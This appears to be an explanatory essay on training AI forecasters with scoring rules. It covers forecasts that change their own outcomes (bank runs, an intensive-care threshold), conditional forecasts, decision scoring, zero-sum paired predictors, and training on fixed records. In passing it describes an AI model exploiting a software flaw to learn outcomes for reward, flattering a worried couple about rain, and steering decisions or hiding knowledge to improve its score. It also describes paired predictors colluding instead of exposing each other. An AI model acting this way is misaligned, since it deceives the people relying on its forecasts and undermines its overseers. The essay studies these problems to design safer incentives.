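A good score shows that a model's probabilities did well on the questions it answered, but the model may still behave strangely elsewhere. Damani and colleagues showed one version of their model 500 written analyses of possible errors, then trained it on mathematics. On questions from other subjects, this version had the best calibration of any they tested, with an ECE of 0.18, but its accuracy was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only for correctness.

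The researchers read the model's answers and found that it often identified the right answer in its reasoning but then submitted an unrelated number. They told it in the prompt not to do this, and accuracy rose to 49.8%. A developer who looked only at calibration would have chosen this version.

The reward also depends little on how a model gets its information. AlphaBet's reward combines the Brier score with checks that the answer has the right format and that the model uses only tools that exist. The surrounding software, not the reward, prevents the model from reading articles published after the forecast date. If that software had a flaw, a model that used the flaw to find the outcome would earn a higher reward than one that followed the restriction.

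A good score also doesn't show that a model will give its best probability when nobody is scoring it. The training questions don't come from anxious customers, and the model never has to choose between being accurate and pleasing someone when it answers them. A model could learn to give honest probabilities on forecasting questions and still tell a couple planning an outdoor wedding that they needn't worry about rain. The developer can find out only by testing the model in ordinary conversations like that one.

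## Forecasts that change the outcome

Telling the wedding couple that there is a 70% chance of rain doesn't make rain more likely. McCarthy assumed that forecasters could not influence the event when he worked out which rules reward honesty, and this holds for weather forecasters. But a forecast that a bank will fail can make the failure more likely, because depositors who read it may withdraw their money. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives other examples. A forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers to other roads, and a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases may lead a government to prevent them.

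### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast $r$ that a certain bank will suffer a run this month. The higher the forecast, the more depositors withdraw their money, so the actual chance of a run is

$$q = 0.1 + 0.85r.$$

A forecast is *self-consistent* if it is still correct after people have read it. Here that requires $r = 0.1 + 0.85r$, so the only self-consistent forecast is $0.1/0.15$, or about 66.7%.

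The expected Brier penalty is still $(r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, but the second term now changes with the report.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | $(r-q)^2$ | $q(1-q)$ | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.001 | 0.249 | 0.250 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 90% | 86.5% | 0.001 | 0.117 | 0.118 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.050 |

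The system gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one 95% likely. The announcement is off by only five percentage points, so a reader who checked the system's record would find little error. Switching to the logarithmic score doesn't help much, because the best report is then about 99%, which makes a run about 94% likely.

All strictly proper rules share this problem. The convex curve behind any such rule is highest at one of its ends, where the outcome is certain, so a forecaster who can move the event's probability towards that end has a reason to do so. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that strictly proper rules fail to deter this kind of manipulation. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that for any strictly proper rule there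 are situations where exactly one forecast is self-consistent but another gets a better expected score.

### How far the best report can stray

The exaggeration is smaller when the forecast has less influence. Suppose the bank is in real trouble but few depositors read the newspaper, so the chance of a run is $0.6 + 0.2r$. The self-consistent forecast is 75%. The best report under the Brier score is about 83%, which makes the actual chance about 77%.

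If the actual chance rises by $L$ for each unit increase in the forecast, setting the slope of the expected penalty to zero gives

$$r - q = L\left(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The best report is therefore further from 50% than the true probability is, by an amount proportional to the forecaster's influence. This formula applies when $L$ is below one half. Above that, the best report is 0% or 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any smooth response, the gap under the Brier score is at most $L$ times the report's distance from 50%, where $L$ is now the response's steepest slope. For $L=0.2$, the gap can't exceed ten percentage points.

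They also show that, for yes/no events, some proper rule makes the gap as small as we like if we know a limit on the forecaster's influence, but such rules are impractical. To keep the gap in the first bank example to one percentage point, the kind of rule they use in the proof would have to penalize a small error near 67% over a million times as heavily as the same error near 50%. The best report would then be about 73%, with an actual chance of 72%. They prove that any rule with such a guarantee must vary its penalties enormously in this way. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

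We can also change what the forecaster optimizes, by treating the chance that resulted from the last forecast as fixed and choosing the next forecast to score best against it. The forecaster then gains nothing at any step by moving the outcome. In the first bank example, a forecast of 50% leads to a 52.5% chance, so the next forecast is 52.5%, which leads to a 54.6% chance, and so on towards 66.7%.

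This procedure can still have large effects on the world when there are several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of failure are all self-consistent. If the process starts at 50%, it ends at 10% and the bank probably survives, but if it starts at 70%, it ends at 90% and the bank probably fails. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier penalty of 0.09, so the score can't be used to choose between these endings. Most people would prefer the bank to survive, but that preference has to be added separately from the score.

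### When no forecast is correct

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% is too high for these patients, because they then get the extra care and their risk falls to 20%. Any forecast of 70% or less is too low, because they don't get the care and their risk stays at 90%.

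Repeatedly updating the forecast to match the latest results would make it jump back and forth across the threshold. A system that minimized its expected Brier score would report exactly 70%. The patient would then get no extra care and have a 90% risk of dying, and the expected penalty would be $0.2^2 + 0.9\times 0.1 = 0.13$. Any forecast above 70% would get the patient extra care, but its expected penalty would be more than 0.41.

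No correct forecast exists because the hospital's response changes abruptly at 70%. Suppose instead that the share of patients who get extra care rises steadily from none at a forecast of 65% to all at 75%. A forecast of about 68% is then self-consistent. But only about 31% of these patients would get the care, so self-consistency alone is a poor goal for a hospital.

### Forecasting each option separately

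The hospital would do better to ask what the patient's risk is with extra care and what it is without. The answers are 20% and 90%, and publishing them doesn't make either one wrong. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action the question specifies. If the patient's family read the forecast and gave up hope, and this affected the patient's recovery, the forecast could still change the risk with or without extra care.

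Vague options cause the same problem. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much they would enjoy each of several restaurants without saying what they would order, so the forecast could still influence their choice of dish. More detailed options reduce this influence, but there may be very many of them.

Scoring these *conditional forecasts* is harder than asking for them, because the hospital observes only what happens under the option it chooses. If the patient's risk is 20% with extra care and 90% without it, honest forecasts have an expected Brier penalty of 0.16 with the care and 0.09 without, since the outcome is more predictable at 90%. The system can get the lower penalty by reporting 90% without extra care and 95% with it. The hospital then withholds the care, so the 90% forecast turns out to be correct and the false 95% forecast is never tested.

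Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They proved that if a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both the best choice and an honest forecast for it from a single forecaster. Boeken and colleagues show more broadly that if we don't know how people will respond to a forecast, we can't rely on an ordinary proper score to reward honesty, even about the option they choose.

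One solution is to choose at random some of the time. Suppose the hospital picks the better-looking option 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and divides each penalty by the probability of the option it picked. An honest system then has an expected penalty of $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$ whichever option looks better, so steering the hospital would not lower its expected penalty. But 1% of patients get what everyone believes is the worse treatment. People may refuse to follow through when that treatment is bad enough, and if they make its probability tiny, training needs a huge number of cases before it comes up.

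Boeken and colleagues propose another solution for when the same forecast applies to many cases. If $n$ patients receive the same treatment and a fraction $\hat p$ of them die, the penalty for a forecast of $r$ is

$$(\hat p-r)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The second term removes the part of the gap expected from chance, so the expected penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the true risk. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of zero under either treatment, and predictable deaths no longer improve the score. However, the method requires at least two cases for each treatment the hospital uses, so it can't be applied to a particular bank run, which happens only once. If patients differ and we group them by their forecasts, the method, like calibration error, also gives no credit for discrimination between higher-risk and lower-risk patients.

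### Paying for good results

The hospital could instead reward the forecaster when patients do well. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. They show that the rules rewarding honest recommendations are equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's success, much as Savage suggested for the geologist.

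For example, the hospital might sell an expert up to 100 shares that each pay \$1 if the patient survives. The first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. If the expert recommends extra care, they expect an 80% chance of survival, so they buy shares until the price reaches 80 cents, for an expected profit of \$31.60. If they recommend no extra care, their expected profit is 45 cents. The expert therefore recommends the better treatment, and the number of shares they buy reveals the chance of survival.

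With more than two outcomes, the number of shares the expert buys no longer reveals the probability of each outcome. Suppose the hospital counts a full recovery as 1, survival with a lasting disability as 0.5 and death as 0. One treatment gives an 80% chance of full recovery and a 20% chance of death. Another gives a 60% chance of full recovery and a 40% chance of disability. Both have an expected value of 0.8, so the expert buys the same number of shares for either one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any rule that never gives the expert a reason to recommend a worse action has this limit. Such a rule can strictly reward honesty about the expected value of the recommended action, but not about the separate probabilities of its outcomes.

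Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit by adding an assumption. If the hospital knows that the best option always beats the others by more than 0.1 on its scale, it can add a proper score worth at most 0.1. The expert then has a reason to forecast every outcome of the recommended treatment honestly, but the added score is too small to make a worse treatment attractive.

Decision scoring makes the reward depend on values again, because somebody has to choose the 0.5. The hospital could judge each patient's outcome as it occurs instead of writing down its values beforehand. But the expert's reward would then depend on the hospital's approval, so the expert could gain by influencing how the hospital judges the outcome.

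### Setting two predictors against each other

Hudson proposes a way to get honest forecasts and the best action without putting the decision-maker's aims into the score. Two predictors forecast the outcome of every option. After the hospital acts, each predictor's reward is the other's Brier penalty minus its own, so the two rewards always add up to zero. An option whose outcome is easier to predict lowers both predictors' penalties equally, so neither gains by getting the hospital to choose it.

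The hospital also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. For each option, it uses the more favorable forecast, then chooses the option that looks best. Suppose both predictors know that the risk is 20% with extra care and 90% without it.

- If both are honest, the hospital gives the care and both expect a reward of 0.
- If one claims that the risk with care is 95%, the hospital uses the other's forecast of 20% and gives the care anyway. The dishonest predictor expects to lose $(0.95-0.20)^2 = 0.56$.
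- If both claim 95%, the hospital withholds the care and both expect 0. But either of them could now report 20%, which would make the hospital give the care, and expect to gain 0.56.
- If one claims that the risk without care is 5%, the hospital withholds the care and that predictor expects to lose $(0.05-0.90)^2 = 0.72$.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the hospital chooses the best option and receives honest forecasts for it. The predictors have no reason to lie about the other options, although small errors in those forecasts may not lower their scores. He also proves that any scoring rule that achieves this while treating all outcomes alike must be zero-sum.

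The main objection is that the proof assumes both predictors know the true probabilities. If only one does, it can gain more by hiding the fact that extra care works. Suppose the second predictor wrongly puts the risk at 40% with extra care and 35% without, while the first knows that the correct figures are 20% and 90%. If the first reports the correct figures, the hospital gives the care, and the first gains only $(0.40-0.20)^2 = 0.04$. If it instead matches the second predictor's 40% for care, the hospital relies on the second predictor's 35% and withholds the care, and the first gains $(0.35-0.90)^2 \approx 0.30$.

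Training two copies of one model would make large differences in knowledge between them less likely. However, the copies may make the same mistakes, and identical forecasts always receive a reward of 0, whether they are right or wrong. If the models learned a goal other than maximizing their scores, they might also cooperate instead of exposing each other's false forecasts.

A simpler way to use two predictors is to have one recommend a treatment and earn a reward based on how well the patient does, while the other forecasts the result of that treatment and receives an ordinary proper score. The second predictor can't influence the choice of treatment, so it has no incentive to try. The two predictors don't need to have the same information. Unlike Hudson's design, this one requires someone to judge how well the patient did.

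So far, the evidence that zero-sum training works comes from a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson deliberately let the models learn to influence the decision during training. With an ordinary score, they became more accurate about the action taken, but their accuracy across all actions eventually fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With a zero-sum score, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving, even when the two forecasts came from randomly altered versions of the same model. Small disagreements between the forecasts therefore didn't stop the method from working in this setting.

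### Keeping consequences out of training

Bengio and colleagues require that training never receive feedback from the consequences of the system's deployed predictions, rather than trying to design a score that is safe to apply to forecasts that influence their own outcomes. The system, called the Predictor, learns from a fixed set of data. Developers must not reward it for what happened after it published a forecast, or choose between versions of it by comparing their errors after deployment. They can later add the consequences they observe to the data for a new training run, as ordinary observations.

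The Predictor can still forecast its own effects. The software around it might query it for the chance of a run if 67% is published, and look for a number that, when published, matches the predicted chance. In the first bank example, it would find the self-consistent forecast. When there are several such forecasts, the software chooses among them by explicit written criteria, so people can audit and dispute the preference for a surviving bank.

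When no self-consistent forecast exists, Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing one that comes close. This would be a bad idea at the hospital, because the mismatch is smallest at 70%, where the actual risk is 90%, so the software would publish the same harmful forecast that gets the best Brier score. The software would need to withhold the forecast, as the design allows, or give a separate forecast for each treatment.

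Training on a fixed record protects honesty because a model's forecasts can't change what has already happened, such as a bank failure in 2008. McCarthy's assumption holds again, so a proper score rewards honest forecasts as usual. But developers give up several things by training this way.

First, the record may not show how well forecasts do once people read them. Suppose it covers 1,000 banks with no published forecasts, and 10% of them had a run. A system that forecasts 10% for each bank is perfectly calibrated on this record. If a newspaper publishes that forecast about the first bank, the chance of a run becomes 18.5%. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding data from small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes. It is uncertain whether a system could learn how real depositors behave from such cases.

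A system trained on a fixed record is also slower to correct. If depositors become more nervous, it stays wrong until the next training run, while a system that learns from each week's results can adjust. A record of past events is also open to the leaks that make tests on resolved questions unreliable. Sealing some forecasts until the event is over would avoid both the leaks and the forecasts' influence on the outcome. But their scores would measure how well the system predicts events when nobody has read its forecast, and events may turn out differently when people have.

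Retraining can bring the problem back in another form. Suppose the hospital's records show that only 20% of patients with a 90% forecast risk of death died, but omit the extra care they received. A system trained on these records may rate similar patients as low risk, and the hospital would then stop giving them the care that kept earlier patients alive. The records have to include the treatment as well as the forecast and the outcome.

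A fixed record also doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore its influence after deployment. Hudson points out that a model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, and keep doing so once its forecasts affect events. Competition between companies could have a similar effect without any training signal. Customers who keep buying from the company whose published forecasts come true most often may favor one whose system makes events more predictable. Bengio and colleagues' rule can forbid developers to choose between versions in this way, but it doesn't apply to customers.
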